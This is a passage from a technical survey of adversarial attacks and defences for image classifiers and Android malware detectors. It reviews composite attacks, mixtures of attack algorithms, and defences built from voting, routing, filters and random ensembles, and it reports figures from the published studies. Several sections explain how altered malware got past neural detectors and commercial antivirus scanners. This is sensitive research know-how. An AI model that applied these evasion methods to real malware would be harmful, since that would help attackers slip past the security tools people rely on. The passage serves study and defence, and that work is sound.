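Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, let the attacker use the full amount of every type. Their composite attack applies up to six changes one after another:

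$$x_{\text{adv}} = A_{\pi(n)}(\cdots A_{\pi(2)}(A_{\pi(1)}(x))).$$

Each $A$ is one kind of change, and $\pi$ gives the order. The attacker can shift the hue by any amount, multiply the saturation and the contrast each by 0.7 to 1.3, raise or lower the brightness by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and rotate the picture by up to 10 degrees. The sixth change is l-infinity noise of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or 4/255 on ImageNet. The attack uses gradient steps to choose the strength of each change in turn.

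The same changes can produce different pictures when applied in a different order. Suppose a pixel has a value of 0.9. Raising the brightness by 0.2 takes it to the maximum of 1, and multiplying by 0.7 then gives 0.70. In the other order, multiplying gives 0.63 and brightening then gives 0.83.

Hsiung and colleagues measured the effect of order on an ImageNet network trained on l-infinity noise. Noise alone succeeded 46.3% of the time.

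| Change combined with noise | Success rate, noise last | Success rate, noise first |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | 72.3% | 64.6% |
| Rotation | 60.6% | 52.5% |
| Contrast | 58.2% | 48.8% |

The attack worked better with the noise last in all three cases, and also with saturation and brightness. This is probably because the attack fits each change to the picture as it stands at that step. Noise added last is fitted to the picture the classifier will see, whereas a later rotation or contrast change can spoil noise added first.

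Six changes can be applied in 720 different orders. The attack learns a good order from the loss instead of trying them all. Compared with random orders, this raised the success rate by an average of 9 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 points on ImageNet.

These experiments also show that combining attack types can do more damage than choosing one. The table covers the five changes other than noise, against three CIFAR-10 networks. An attacker who chooses one change per picture can have a success rate no higher than the sum of the separate success rates.

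| CIFAR-10 network | Best single change | Ceiling for choosing one | All five, random order | All five, learned order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.4% | 28.7% | 37.4% | 53.6% |
| Trained on l-infinity noise | 19.3% | 51.3% | 63.8% | 75.5% |
| Trained on composite attacks | 5.7% | 15.3% | 15.2% | 19.8% |

With a learned order, the composite attack exceeded the ceiling for all three networks. The networks therefore classified many pictures correctly after each change alone but not after all five together. The ceilings may be somewhat too low, because Engstrom and colleagues found that gradient steps can miss successful rotations. But rotation would have to be far more effective than these tests suggest to close a gap of over 20 points.

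The network in the last row had trained on composite attacks that included noise, which helped but left it far from safe. Against all six changes in a learned order, a similar network that had also trained on learned orders was 21.8% accurate, compared with 3.7% for the network trained on l-infinity noise alone. However, it was less accurate than the noise-trained network on unaltered pictures (82.1% compared with 87.0%) and under noise alone (46.6% compared with 53.5%). On ImageNet, composite training raised accuracy against the full attack from 2.8% to 11.8%.

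### Why results under the two budget rules are not comparable

A drop in accuracy under a composite attack reflects both the benefit of combining types and the benefit of a larger total budget, so these figures don't show that composite attacks find better combinations than affine ones. If the limits are the same, an attacker who may use every type in full can do anything the affine attacker can do, and more. Suppose two kinds of noise each lower a linear classifier's score by 10 when used in full. Splitting the budget between them lowers the score by 10 at most, while using both in full can lower it by 20, even though neither kind makes the other more effective.

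The limits on each attack type also differ. Tramèr and Boneh allowed rotations three times as large as Hsiung and colleagues did and also allowed shifts, but they allowed only half as much noise on CIFAR-10. To isolate the effect of the budget rule, a tester would have to run both attacks on the same network with the same limits.

Which rule is more realistic depends on what the limits are for. If they are meant to keep a picture looking natural, several changes that would each be acceptable alone may look unnatural together, and splitting the budget is a rough way to allow for this. For a program, the main requirement is that it still works. An attacker who adds unused code can usually rename variables as well, so there is less reason to make the attacker choose one attack type or split the budget.

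### Mixtures of attacks on Android malware detectors

In *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*, Li and Li (2020) studied malware attackers who combine several methods. They tested six Android malware detectors against 26 attacks. The detectors were neural networks that read 10,000 yes-or-no features of an app, such as whether it asks for the user's location. One had no added defence, two were each trained on a single attack, and one was trained on a mixture of four attacks. The last two were ensembles, which combine the scores of several networks, and were trained on the same mixture.

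Ten of the attacks followed gradients, and four did without them. Five used an existing tool that disguises a program's code. Another four were transfer attacks, which the researchers built against the other detectors and then tried on the target. The remaining three were mixtures:

- The "max" attacker runs four gradient-based methods on an app and keeps the result that raises the detector's loss most.
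- The repeated version starts again from that result, for up to five rounds.
- The strongest version also repeats, but adds a fifth method that moves the app's features towards those of harmless apps.

Li and Li used two collections of apps. Drebin contains 5,615 malicious apps from before 2013, and a newer collection from the Androzoo repository contains 15,467. They attacked 800 malicious apps from each. The table gives the share of the attacked Drebin apps that each detector still caught, and the share of unaltered harmless apps that it wrongly flagged (its false positives).

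| Detector | One attack (l2 steps) | "Max" | Repeated | Repeated, with fifth method | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 0.63% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.32% |
| Trained on one attack (FGSM) | 96.00% | 30.13% | 22.75% | 4.50% | 2.45% |
| Trained on one attack (Adam) | 89.38% | 45.00% | 15.00% | 14.88% | 1.45% |
| Trained on the mixture | 96.00% | 71.13% | 65.13% | 63.13% | 3.66% |
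| Ensemble | 94.50% | 71.00% | 38.25% | 36.13% | 4.96% |
| Ensemble with more varied members | 96.50% | 79.63% | 52.75% | 51.00% | 3.69% |

Testing the detector in the second row against only the attack in the first column would have made it look far more robust than it is. The other three methods in the mixture left it with 93.5%, 48.75% and 41.5% accuracy. Choosing the best of the four for each app lowered accuracy to 30.13%, and repeating the choice lowered it to 22.75%. The fifth method was fairly weak by itself, leaving 66.75%, but adding it to the repeated mixture cut accuracy to 4.5%.

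These mixtures combine attack algorithms, not attack types. All the methods could make the same permitted changes to an app, and "l2" describes only how one method chooses its steps. The second detector's true robust accuracy against those changes was therefore at most 4.5%, not 96%.

Training on the mixture raised accuracy against the strongest mixture from 4.5% to 63.13%. The detector also missed only 1.59% of unaltered malware, compared with 3.72% for the undefended network. The main drawback was that false alarms rose from about 3 in every 1,000 harmless apps for the undefended network to about 37. Training on a single attack had already raised the number to 14 or 25, so only part of the increase came from using a mixture.

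In the newer collection, the mixture-trained network caught only 19.13% of the malicious apps under the strongest attack, while the networks trained on one attack caught 3.13% and 0.25%. Attacks that imitate harmless apps were also much more effective on this collection, and one of them alone reduced the mixture-trained network's detection rate to 22.88%. Li and Li suggest that the malicious apps in the newer collection may resemble harmless ones more closely.

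The tests with the code-disguising tool did combine different types of change, applying four techniques first separately and then together. On the newer apps, the mixture-trained network caught at least 86% of the malware under each technique alone but 48.28% under all four. The four separate error rates add up to about 20%, while the combined error rate was 52%, so combining the techniques seems to have done more damage than choosing one could. But every detector's combined result is a multiple of 1/29, so the test may have included as few as 29 apps. On Drebin, the same combination did little damage, and every detector still caught at least 90% of the malware.

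### Ensembles, commercial scanners and apps that no longer run

On Drebin, both ensembles did worse against the repeated mixtures than the single network trained on the same mixture. On the newer apps they did much better, catching 59.63% and 72.75% under the four-method repeated mixture, compared with 29.75% for the single network. They also generally resisted transfer attacks better, but they raised more false alarms than the single network on both collections.

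Li and Li conclude that an ensemble helps when its members are already robust enough. Their theorem supports part of this. If the members' errors are not negatively correlated, the error in the ensemble's scores is at least the best member's error divided by the number of members. With five networks, it is at least a fifth of the best member's error. The theorem sets no upper limit, so an ensemble of weak networks can still fail badly. It also doesn't explain why the ensembles did better on one collection and worse on the other.

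Li and Li then tried their strongest mixture on VirusTotal, an online service that checks files with more than 70 antivirus scanners. They altered 800 Drebin apps to fool their more varied ensemble and submitted both the originals and the altered versions. At least 24 scanners detected about 99% of the originals, but fewer than 25 detected most of the altered versions. No altered app escaped every scanner. Kaspersky, ESET-NOD32 and F-Secure were barely affected, while McAfee, Comodo and Symantec missed many more.

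This shows that an attack developed against one detector can weaken others unknown to the attacker. But lower counts don't mean that the apps would have escaped detection in practice. Li and Li labelled an app malicious if at least five scanners flagged it, so an app flagged by 20 would still count as malicious. The comparison also didn't include apps that the researchers had unpacked and rebuilt without the attack, so some of the drop could come from rebuilding the files.

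Another problem is that many of the altered apps may not have worked. Li and Li picked ten at random to run in an emulator, a program that imitates a phone. They excluded two because the originals didn't run either. Of the other eight, three ran properly, two installed but failed to run, and three couldn't be installed. Eight apps are too few for a reliable estimate, but enough to cast doubt on the larger results. A broken app that evades a scanner does no harm, so the success rates probably overstate the threat.

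### Later work on mixtures

Li, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *PAD*, tried to build a detector that would withstand repeated mixtures of attacks. PAD pairs the malware detector with a second network that looks for signs of tampering. If the second network flags an app that the first classifies as harmless, the system returns "not sure" and leaves the app for further analysis. The researchers trained both networks against an attack that can switch methods at every step.

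The design aims to give the attacker's search problem a single peak. A search that climbs towards it should get close to the top in one run, so starting again from the result should add little. The researchers prove this under certain smoothness conditions. In practice, the condition for a single peak held only approximately on one of their two collections.

They tested the system on Drebin and on Malscan, a collection of apps from 2011 to 2018. For the attacks in the table, the attacker knew about both networks.

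| Collection | Detector | "Max" | Repeated | Imitating 30 harmless apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Trained on a mixture | 80.64% | 69.64% | 70.64% |
| Drebin | PAD | 89.09% | 88.73% | 74.27% |
| Malscan | Trained on a mixture | 61.77% | 47.07% | 52.48% |
| Malscan | PAD | 85.26% | 83.45% | 53.68% |

Repeating the mixture lowered the ordinary mixture-trained detector's accuracy by 11 to 15 points, but lowered PAD's by less than 2. An attack outside the mixture did far more damage to PAD. It needs no gradients and makes 30 versions of the malware, each meant to resemble a different harmless app, then keeps one that evades detection. With only one harmless app to imitate, it left PAD with 94.18% accuracy on Drebin. Training against a mixture therefore protects mainly against the methods in the mixture and others that search in similar ways.

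PAD also raised more false alarms than an undefended network. Even without the "not sure" answers, it wrongly flagged 2.36% of harmless apps on Drebin and 8.58% on Malscan, compared with 0.45% and 2.73% for the undefended network.

The researchers also checked more carefully whether altered apps still worked. They took 100 apps from each collection and used an automated tool to compare the altered versions with the originals. On Drebin, 80 of the unaltered apps passed the test, and 65 to 68 passed after each of three attacks. In the other collection, 76 passed before the attacks and 58 to 65 afterwards. Most altered apps therefore still worked, a much better rate than three out of eight. This makes it harder to attribute the threat from mixtures to broken files, although an automated test can miss a malicious function that has stopped working.

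An attacker also doesn't always need a mixture if a single attack is strong enough. *DeepTrust* (2025) tested Android malware detectors against one attack at three strengths. An undefended network caught 75.4% of unaltered malware, but only 15.3% under the weakest setting and 5.2% under the strongest. A system that passes each app through several different networks did better, but still caught only 40.1% under the weakest setting and 10.6% under the strongest.

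## Can several specialised defences be joined to cover every attack type?

Instead of training one classifier on every attack type, a defender can join defences that each work well against one type. The combination rarely keeps the full protection of each defence, because the attacker can also exploit the rule that joins them. That rule might take a vote, choose a specialist for each input, block any input that a filter flags, or pick a classifier at random. Choosing a specialist looks the most promising against several kinds of noise, but researchers have tested most joined defences against only one attack type.

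### Voting and averaging

Suppose three networks vote on each input, each trained on one kind of noise: l-infinity, l2 or l1. When an attacker uses l1 noise, only one network has trained on it, and the other two outvote that network if they make the same mistake. Adding a network trained on a fourth attack type can make this worse, because it may add another unreliable vote whenever the attacker uses one of the first three.

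Averaging the networks' probabilities has a similar weakness, since a confident wrong answer can outweigh a less confident correct one. Suppose an attacker adds noise to a photograph of a cat. The noise specialist gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 and "dog" 0.3, but the rotation specialist gives "cat" 0.05 and "dog" 0.95. The averages are 0.375 for cat and 0.625 for dog. Tramèr and Boneh warn that two classifiers, each robust to one attack type, may be robust to neither once they are joined.

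Voting should work better if most of the voters have some resistance to most attacks. *ATHENA* (2020) takes this approach with many weak defences, each of which transforms the image differently before classifying it. How well each transformation works depends on the attack, so the design relies on many varied voters. The Android malware ensembles described earlier also had varied members, with mixed results.

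An attacker who knows about the vote can target all the voters at once. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested this on a system for recognising handwritten digits. It had one general classifier and up to 20 specialists, each trained on a subset of the digits, such as those that attacks most often confuse with a 7. (They specialised in digits, not in attack types.) If the classifiers disagreed, the system could reject the input as suspicious. The attack minimised

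$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \sum_j J(f_j(x+\delta), y^*),$$

where $y^*$ is the wrong label that the attacker wants, $J$ is a penalty that falls as classifier $f_j$ moves towards that label, and $c$ sets the balance between fooling the classifiers and keeping the change small. The sum covers every classifier that can give the answer $y^*$.

The attack made all the relevant classifiers choose the same wrong digit for every picture tested. The average l2 change was 2.50, compared with 1.38 for a single undefended network. He et al. consider 2.50 small, but it is above the limit of 2 that Tramèr and Boneh later used for the same digits. By that standard, the vote gave some protection, though much less than its designers had hoped.

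A newer approach weights the networks differently for each input. Meymani and Razavi-Far (2025), in *Divided We Fall*, combine nine networks in a "mixture of experts". One expert is first trained on unaltered pictures, and the other eight on noise from two attack algorithms. A small extra network, the gate, uses the picture to assign each expert a weight, and the system adds up the experts' weighted scores. The researchers then train the gate and all nine experts together, so the result is closer to one large jointly trained network than to a set of independent defences.

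On CIFAR-10, the mixture was 91.2% accurate on unaltered pictures and 64.2% accurate under l-infinity noise of up to 8/255. A single adversarially trained network scored 88.0% and 58.1%. However, an undefended network was still 37.1% accurate under the same noise, while Tramèr and Boneh's undefended network had 0% accuracy under noise half as strong. The test was therefore probably too weak, and true accuracy under noise could be much lower. Both attack algorithms used l-infinity noise, so the results give no evidence that the experts can together cover different attack types.

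### Routing each input to a specialist

A router predicts the attack type and passes the input to the matching specialist, so the other specialists can't outvote that one. Tramèr and Boneh describe a simple router for CIFAR-10. When their attack rotates or shifts a picture, it fills the empty space at the edges with black. The router can send any picture with these black pixels to the rotation specialist and everything else to the noise specialist.

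If the router never makes a mistake, the system is 71.0% accurate under noise and 82.6% under rotation and shift, the same as the two specialists. Its average robust accuracy is 76.8%, which is the best possible with these specialists. A network trained jointly to do well on average reaches 73.0%.

Against an attacker who chooses the attack type for each picture, even a perfect router could do better or worse than joint training. Noise fools the noise specialist on 29.0% of pictures, and rotation fools the rotation specialist on 17.4%. Depending on how much these errors overlap, a perfect router's union accuracy, the share of pictures it classifies correctly under both attacks, is between 53.6% and 71.0%. Tramèr and Boneh's best jointly trained network had a union accuracy of 65.7%.

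The attacker can also try to fool the router. If a picture already has a nearly black border, faint noise might turn the border fully black and send the picture to the rotation specialist, which has 0% accuracy under noise. An attacker who can combine types can do this more easily by rotating the picture slightly to create black corners and then adding noise. The router also relies on black corners to detect rotation, but they are a side effect of one way of rotating pictures and may be missing in a real attack. For example, tilting the camera produces a rotated picture without black corners.

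In *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness*, Maini, Chen and colleagues (2022) present PROTECTOR, which uses a trained router to classify the type of alteration and send the input to the specialist trained against it. They argue that the attacker faces a trade-off, because an alteration that fools the router tends to be less effective against the specialist that receives it.

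The standard CIFAR-10 limits show why this is plausible. An l1 attacker with a limit of 12 does most damage by changing a few values a lot. To make the change look like l-infinity noise, they would have to spread it over all 3,072 values in the picture, changing each by only about 0.004. The l-infinity specialist has trained on changes eight times as large, so it should handle the disguised attack easily.

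PROTECTOR did over 5% better than earlier adversarial training methods against the union of l1, l2 and l-infinity noise on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Maini and colleagues also report large gains when they added spatial and colour changes. These tests are the broadest of any joined defence discussed here, and they are good evidence that routing can work when the attacker has to choose one type. If the attacker can combine types, the trade-off between misleading the router and fooling the specialist may disappear, since they could use a different alteration for each.

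Another option is to use specialists only during training. *Mutual Adversarial Training* (2021) uses a specialist for each attack type to help train a single general network, so attackers have no router to fool.

### Filters in series

Another option is to pass each input through several filters and block it if any of them flags it. Each filter can then cover a single attack type, because it can block an input on its own. But every filter also blocks some harmless inputs.

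Suppose each of five filters wrongly blocks 1% of harmless emails. If they all block the same emails, the total is still 1%. If they make their mistakes independently, the total is $1 - 0.99^5 \approx 4.9\%$, and if they never block the same email, it is 5%. To guarantee a total of at most 1%, the defender would have to limit each filter to 0.2%, which usually means making it less sensitive to attacks.

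An attacker who knows all five filters can search for an input that passes them all, so multiplying their miss rates overstates the protection. If each filter misses 20% of attacks, multiplying gives a combined miss rate of $0.2^5 \approx 0.03\%$, which is right only if the misses are independent.

He and colleagues did this with three published detectors for attacked CIFAR-10 pictures. They combined the detectors and the classifier into one function with an extra class for blocked inputs. If $F_i(x)$ is the classifier's score for class $i$, and detector $j$ objects when its score $D_j(x)$ is above zero, the score of the extra class is

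$$\left(\max_j D_j(x) + 1\right)\max_i F_i(x).$$

For example, suppose the highest score among the ordinary classes is 5. If the highest detector score is 0.2, the extra class scores 6 and the system blocks the picture. If the attacker lowers the highest detector score to $-0.2$, the extra class scores 4 and the picture gets through. The attacker can use an ordinary attack algorithm to look for any wrong label other than "blocked".

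Fooling the undefended network took an average l2 change of 0.11. Fooling it and all three detectors took 0.18, still far below today's usual limit of 0.5. The detectors had similar weaknesses, as He and colleagues showed by attacking each one separately and then trying the altered pictures on the others:

| Detector attacked | Also fooled Gong's | Also fooled Metzen's | Also fooled Feinman's |
|---|---|---|---|
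| Gong's | – | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's | 51% | – | 92% |
| Feinman's | 21% | 18% | – |

Feinman's detector added almost nothing to the other two, because pictures that fooled either of the others nearly always fooled it too. To decide whether another filter is worth its false positives, a defender should therefore check how many attacks it blocks that the existing filters miss.

Filters designed for different kinds of noise also gave limited protection. "Feature squeezing" makes one copy of the picture with fewer colours, to remove small changes to many pixels, and a smoothed copy, to remove large changes to a few. It blocks the picture if the classifier's answers on the original and the copies differ too much. Its designers had reported 99.74% detection accuracy against attackers who didn't know about the defence. Warren He and colleagues, who knew about it, got past it with every picture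 they tried.

Evading the two filters together on CIFAR-10 took an average l2 change of 0.601, compared with 0.214 for an undefended network. The increase is substantial, and the average is slightly above today's usual limit. But the attack had to search through filters that hide gradients, so a better algorithm might succeed with smaller changes. He et al. used only l2 changes, so they did not test whether the two filters would complement each other against an attacker limited to l1 or l-infinity noise.

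### Drawing a classifier at random

A defender can also keep the attacker guessing by drawing a classifier at random for each input. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, define such a system by giving each classifier $f_i$ a fixed probability $\alpha_i$, whatever the input. Its expected accuracy on an altered input is

$$\sum_i \alpha_i \mathbf{1}[f_i(x+\delta) = y],$$

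which is the total probability of the classifiers that get it right.

Tramèr and Boneh's two CIFAR-10 specialists make a simple game, since each does badly under the other's attack type: the noise specialist has 9.0% accuracy there and the rotation specialist 0%. If the defender draws the noise specialist with probability $p$, the expected accuracies are

$$\text{under noise: } 71.0p, \qquad \text{under rotation and shift: } 9.0p + 82.6(1-p).$$

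The two accuracies are equal, at about 41%, when $p = 82.6/144.6 \approx 0.57$. If $p$ were higher, the attacker would do better to use rotation, and if it were lower, to use noise. At this $p$, the random draw is much better than always using the noise specialist, which would leave 9% accuracy, but far worse than the jointly trained network, whose union accuracy is 65.7%.

The 41% assumes that the attacker picks an attack type without looking at the picture. An attacker who picks the type for each picture fools the system more often. Suppose each specialist gets a picture right under its own attack type, but the noise specialist gets it wrong under rotation. Rotating the picture fools the system whenever the draw selects the noise specialist, so the expected accuracy on this picture is only 43%. If noise fools the noise specialist on a picture, the accuracy on that picture is zero, since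 noise also fools the rotation specialist. Adding up the cases gives an expected accuracy of at most about 32% over all pictures.

Both figures also assume that a single alteration can fool the two networks as effectively as alterations made separately for each. This may overstate the attacker's success, because the attacker must send the picture before the draw and can't adapt it to the selected network. If noise that fools one network often fails on the other, the system's real accuracy would be higher.

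Repeated tries are a more serious problem. As *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) points out, a randomised classifier may get an altered input right on one draw and wrong on the next, so the attacker can resend the same input until it works. In the example above, the rotated picture succeeds 57% of the time on one try, 82% within two tries and 92% within three. With unlimited tries, the attacker eventually succeeds on every picture, because noise always fools the rotation specialist, which the system will draw at some point. The random draw is therefore most useful when a failed attempt has consequences, such as a banned account.

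Fixing the random choices in advance prevents this kind of retry, because the same input then always gets the same label. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that a classifier that adds random noise to its input performs nearly as well with a fixed set of random draws, if the set is large enough. The theorem doesn't cover a defence that picks at random between two specialists, where fixing the choice would leave the attacker only one specialist to target.

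### What game theory says about random draws

In game theory, an equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing its own. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, show that no equilibrium exists for a two-class task if neither side randomises and the attacker incurs a small penalty for altering inputs. The attacker then moves only inputs close to the boundary between the classes, pushing them across it. After this, the strip on each side of the boundary contains only inputs from the opposite class, so the defender does better by swapping the labels there. The attacker's old alterations are then no longer the best ones, and the cycle starts again. Pinot and colleagues also prove that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers has a better worst-case guarantee.

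*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which both sides should randomise. Half the inputs belong to class A and lie at position 0 on a line. The other half belong to class B and are split equally between positions $-1$ and $1$. The attacker can move any input by up to 1.

One classifier labels anything left of $-1/2$ as class B, and the other labels anything right of $1/2$ as class B. Each has 25% error without an attack and 100% error under attack. If the defender tosses a coin to choose between them, the attacker can still make either classifier misclassify every class B input by moving it to 0. But the attacker has to move a class A input left or right, and either move makes only one of the two classifiers misclassify it, so the error under attack falls to 75%.

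If the attacker always moved class A inputs to the right, the defender could use only the left-hand classifier and cut the error to 50%. The attacker should therefore toss a coin too, which keeps the error at 75% whatever the defender does.

Meunier and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Under mild conditions on the loss,

$$\inf_{\mu}\,\max_{Q}\,\mathbb{E}[L] = \max_{Q}\,\inf_{\mu}\,\mathbb{E}[L],$$

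where $\mu$ is the defender's random mixture of classifiers, and $Q$ is a distribution of altered inputs that the attacker can produce within their limit. The two sides of the equation give the loss when the defender commits first and when the attacker commits first. Moving second therefore gives no advantage once both sides can randomise, and the game always has at least an approximate equilibrium. In the CIFAR-10 example, the gap between 9% and 71% accuracy closes at 41%.

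Costs can also lead both sides to randomise. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) derives conditions under which there is exactly one equilibrium where attacker and defender both randomise. In that equilibrium, the defender's randomising makes the attacker indifferent between attacking and leaving the input alone.

These theorems show that the best random mixture is at least as good as the best fixed classifier, but they don't measure how much better it is or give a way to find it. They also give no guarantee for a mixture of whichever specialists the defender has.

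### Random draws in practice

Most of the large gain that Pinot and colleagues reported from mixing two networks on CIFAR-10 was due to a weak test. They reported that their mixture was 55% accurate under l-infinity noise, compared with 42% for ordinary adversarial training, and that it also did better under l2 noise. Dbouk and Shanbhag used a better attack and found that such mixtures were less robust to l-infinity noise than a single adversarially trained network.

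The original test followed the gradient of the average loss, which can point in a direction that fools none of the classifiers. Suppose an input is 0.9 to the left of one classifier's boundary and 0.9 below another's, and the attacker can move it by 1. Moving it straight right fools the first classifier and moving it straight up fools the second, but following the average gradient moves it diagonally, about 0.71 in each direction, and crosses neither boundary. Dbouk and Shanbhag's algorithm considers the classifiers one at a time and keeps a change only if it doesn't raise the system's expected accuracy.

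Meunier and colleagues measured a smaller benefit. Their mixtures of up to four networks were just over one percentage point more accurate than a single network under l-infinity noise of up to 8/255. Training two networks took about four times as long as ordinary adversarial training, and training four took twelve times as long. A defender with that much computing time might gain more by training one larger network.

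Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, report a much larger gain from mixing different kinds of defence. They measure the accuracy $r_{d,a}$ of each defence $d$ under each attack $a$, then choose the probabilities $\lambda_d$ that solve

$$\max_{\lambda}\,\min_a \sum_d \lambda_d\, r_{d,a}.$$

This is the same calculation as in the two-specialist example, but with a bigger table. Linear programming, a standard method, solves it quickly. Some entries in the table are small groups of networks that vote, so the system can combine voting with a random draw.

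On CIFAR-10, the mixture was 63% accurate under its most damaging attack, compared with 45% for the best single defence. It helped that alterations made for one defence fooled another only about 22% of the time on average. Letting the system reject an input when its members disagreed raised the figure to 82.3%, counting rejections as successes. But accuracy on the unaltered pictures that ordinary users would submit fell substantially, from 96.2% to 82.9%.

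The 63% is the lowest accuracy that any single attack produced when used on every picture, so an attacker who chose the best attack for each picture could push it lower. A new algorithm that isn't in the table could also lower it, as happened to Pinot and colleagues' mixture. All the attacks used l-infinity noise, so it is unclear whether the method would work as well with a separate specialist for each attack type.

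## What can protect a classifier against attack types its designers did not foresee?

Defenders can train a classifier or build specialists only for attack types they know about. Researchers have tried three ways to prepare for unknown types. The first trains the classifier on a broader set of alterations, in the hope that future attacks will fall inside that set or close to it. The second updates the classifier quickly whenever a new attack appears. The third designs the classifier so that the changes available to an attacker can't help them.

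### Testing on attacks left out of training

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, one of the first tests for this problem. It consists of six attacks that developers should not use in training. One is l1 noise and another warps the picture. The other four were new. JPEG changes the picture in its compressed form, Fog and Snow imitate weather, and Gabor covers the picture with a textured pattern. The attacker optimises each effect against the classifier. Random fog or snow did little harm, but light snowflakes with optimised brightness and direction did more harm than heavy random snow.

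The score for an attack $A$ compares the network with specialists trained on that attack:

$$\text{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}.$$

Here $\text{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)$ is the network's accuracy under the attack at strength $\varepsilon_k$, and $\text{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)$ is the best accuracy that adversarial training on $A$ achieved at that strength. If the network's six accuracies add up to 210 points and the six ATA values add up to 420, the score is 50. The score uses six strengths because results at a single strength can be misleading. For example, a network trained on l2 noise seemed to resist weak warping but failed against strong warping. The overall score, mUAR, is the average of the scores for the six attacks.

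Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks on pictures from 100 ImageNet classes. The table shows some of the results.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Score under l-infinity noise | Score on the six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| l-infinity noise up to 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| l-infinity noise up to 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| l-infinity noise up to 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
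| l2 noise, best strength | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| Both kinds, best strengths | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Training on noise helped against attacks that looked nothing like it, but training on stronger noise didn't always help more. Raising the training limit on l-infinity noise from 4/255 to 16/255 improved the score under l-infinity noise by 17 points but lowered the score on the held-out attacks by about 5. A developer who tested only with l-infinity noise would have chosen the network that did worse on the held-out attacks. Lower accuracy on unaltered pictures doesn't explain the drop, because an l2-trained network that classified only 68.3% of them correctly still scored 50.5 on the held-out attacks.

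Joint training on both kinds of noise took twice as much computation as l2 training and brought almost no improvement. The best networks scored about 50, which means they had roughly half the robustness of specialists. Some methods that used no attacked pictures helped a little. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image changes, raised one network's score from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing its ordinary accuracy.

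A later version of ImageNet-UA has eight core attacks, four of which (Pixel, Wood, Glitch and Kaleidoscope) were not in the first version. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) ran these eight attacks and four others on CIFAR-10 networks in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*. A network trained against l2 attacks was 80.3% accurate under Glitch but only 15.0% accurate under Pixel. Its average accuracy over all twelve attacks was 44.3%, but its union accuracy was 0.1%, so an attacker who could choose among the twelve would have succeeded on nearly every picture.

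### Training on a broader set of alterations

One way to cover many image attacks at once is to train on every alteration that a person would barely notice. This needs a measure of how different two pictures look. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used LPIPS, a learned measure that correlates well with human judgement. It feeds both pictures into a neural network and compares the network's internal responses. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of rescaled responses to picture $x$, the distance and the training objective are

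$$d(x,x') = \|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2, \qquad \min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\, d(x,x') \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x', y)\right].$$

Adversarial training on images within a small LPIPS distance of the original is ordinary adversarial training with a different perturbation set. A slight warp, such as a rotation, lies outside a small noise ball, but the picture still looks much the same, so it may be close to the original in LPIPS distance.

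In their 2022 work on unforeseen attackers, Dai and colleagues took another approach, called variation regularisation. They kept a known perturbation set $S$ but added a penalty on how far the attacker can move the network's features:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \left[\max_{x' \in S(x_i)} L(f(x'),y_i) + \lambda \max_{x',x'' \in S(x_i)} \|h(x')-h(x'')\|_2\right].$$

The function $h$ gives the features, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. In most of the experiments, the features were the class scores. Suppose the attacker can produce one version of a picture with scores of 2.0 and 1.0, and another with scores of 1.4 and 1.8. The distance between them is $\sqrt{0.6^2+0.8^2} = 1$, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ the penalty is 0.5. Ordinary adversarial training has no such term, so it allows large changes in the features as long as the loss stays low.

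The penalty helps only if features that are stable under known attacks are also fairly stable under new ones. Let $V(h,S)$ be the average over inputs of the largest distance in the penalty, and let $T$ be a larger, unforeseen perturbation set that contains $S$. Dai and colleagues prove that the loss under $T$ exceeds the loss under $S$ by at most a constant times $V(h,T)$. The defender can't measure $V(h,T)$, so the argument also needs an "expansion function" $s$ for which

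$$V(h,T) \le s(V(h,S)).$$

If $s(v) = 3v$, for example, cutting the variation under known attacks from 2 to 0.5 lowers the ceiling on the variation under new ones from 6 to 1.5. Dai and colleagues prove that a straight-line function like this exists for noise and a well-behaved linear feature extractor. For neural networks they have only measurements, which cover only l2 and l-infinity noise. The results for 315 saved versions of their networks fell below a line with a fairly small slope. If a new attack exploits features that the known attacks hardly affect, such a function may not exist.

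The table compares perceptual training with and without the penalty on CIFAR-10. The l-infinity limit was 8/255 and the l2 limit was 1. StAdv, the warping attack, moves pixels slightly. Union accuracy covers the four attacks listed before it, and the last column gives accuracy under a strong attack within an LPIPS distance of 0.5.

| LPIPS limit in training | Penalty | Unaltered | l-infinity | l2 | Warping | Recolouring | Union | LPIPS attack |
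|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No | 86.6% | 38.8% | 44.3% | 5.8% | 60.8% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | Yes | 85.1% | 31.4% | 37.1% | 44.9% | 80.5% | 24.9% | 29.7% |
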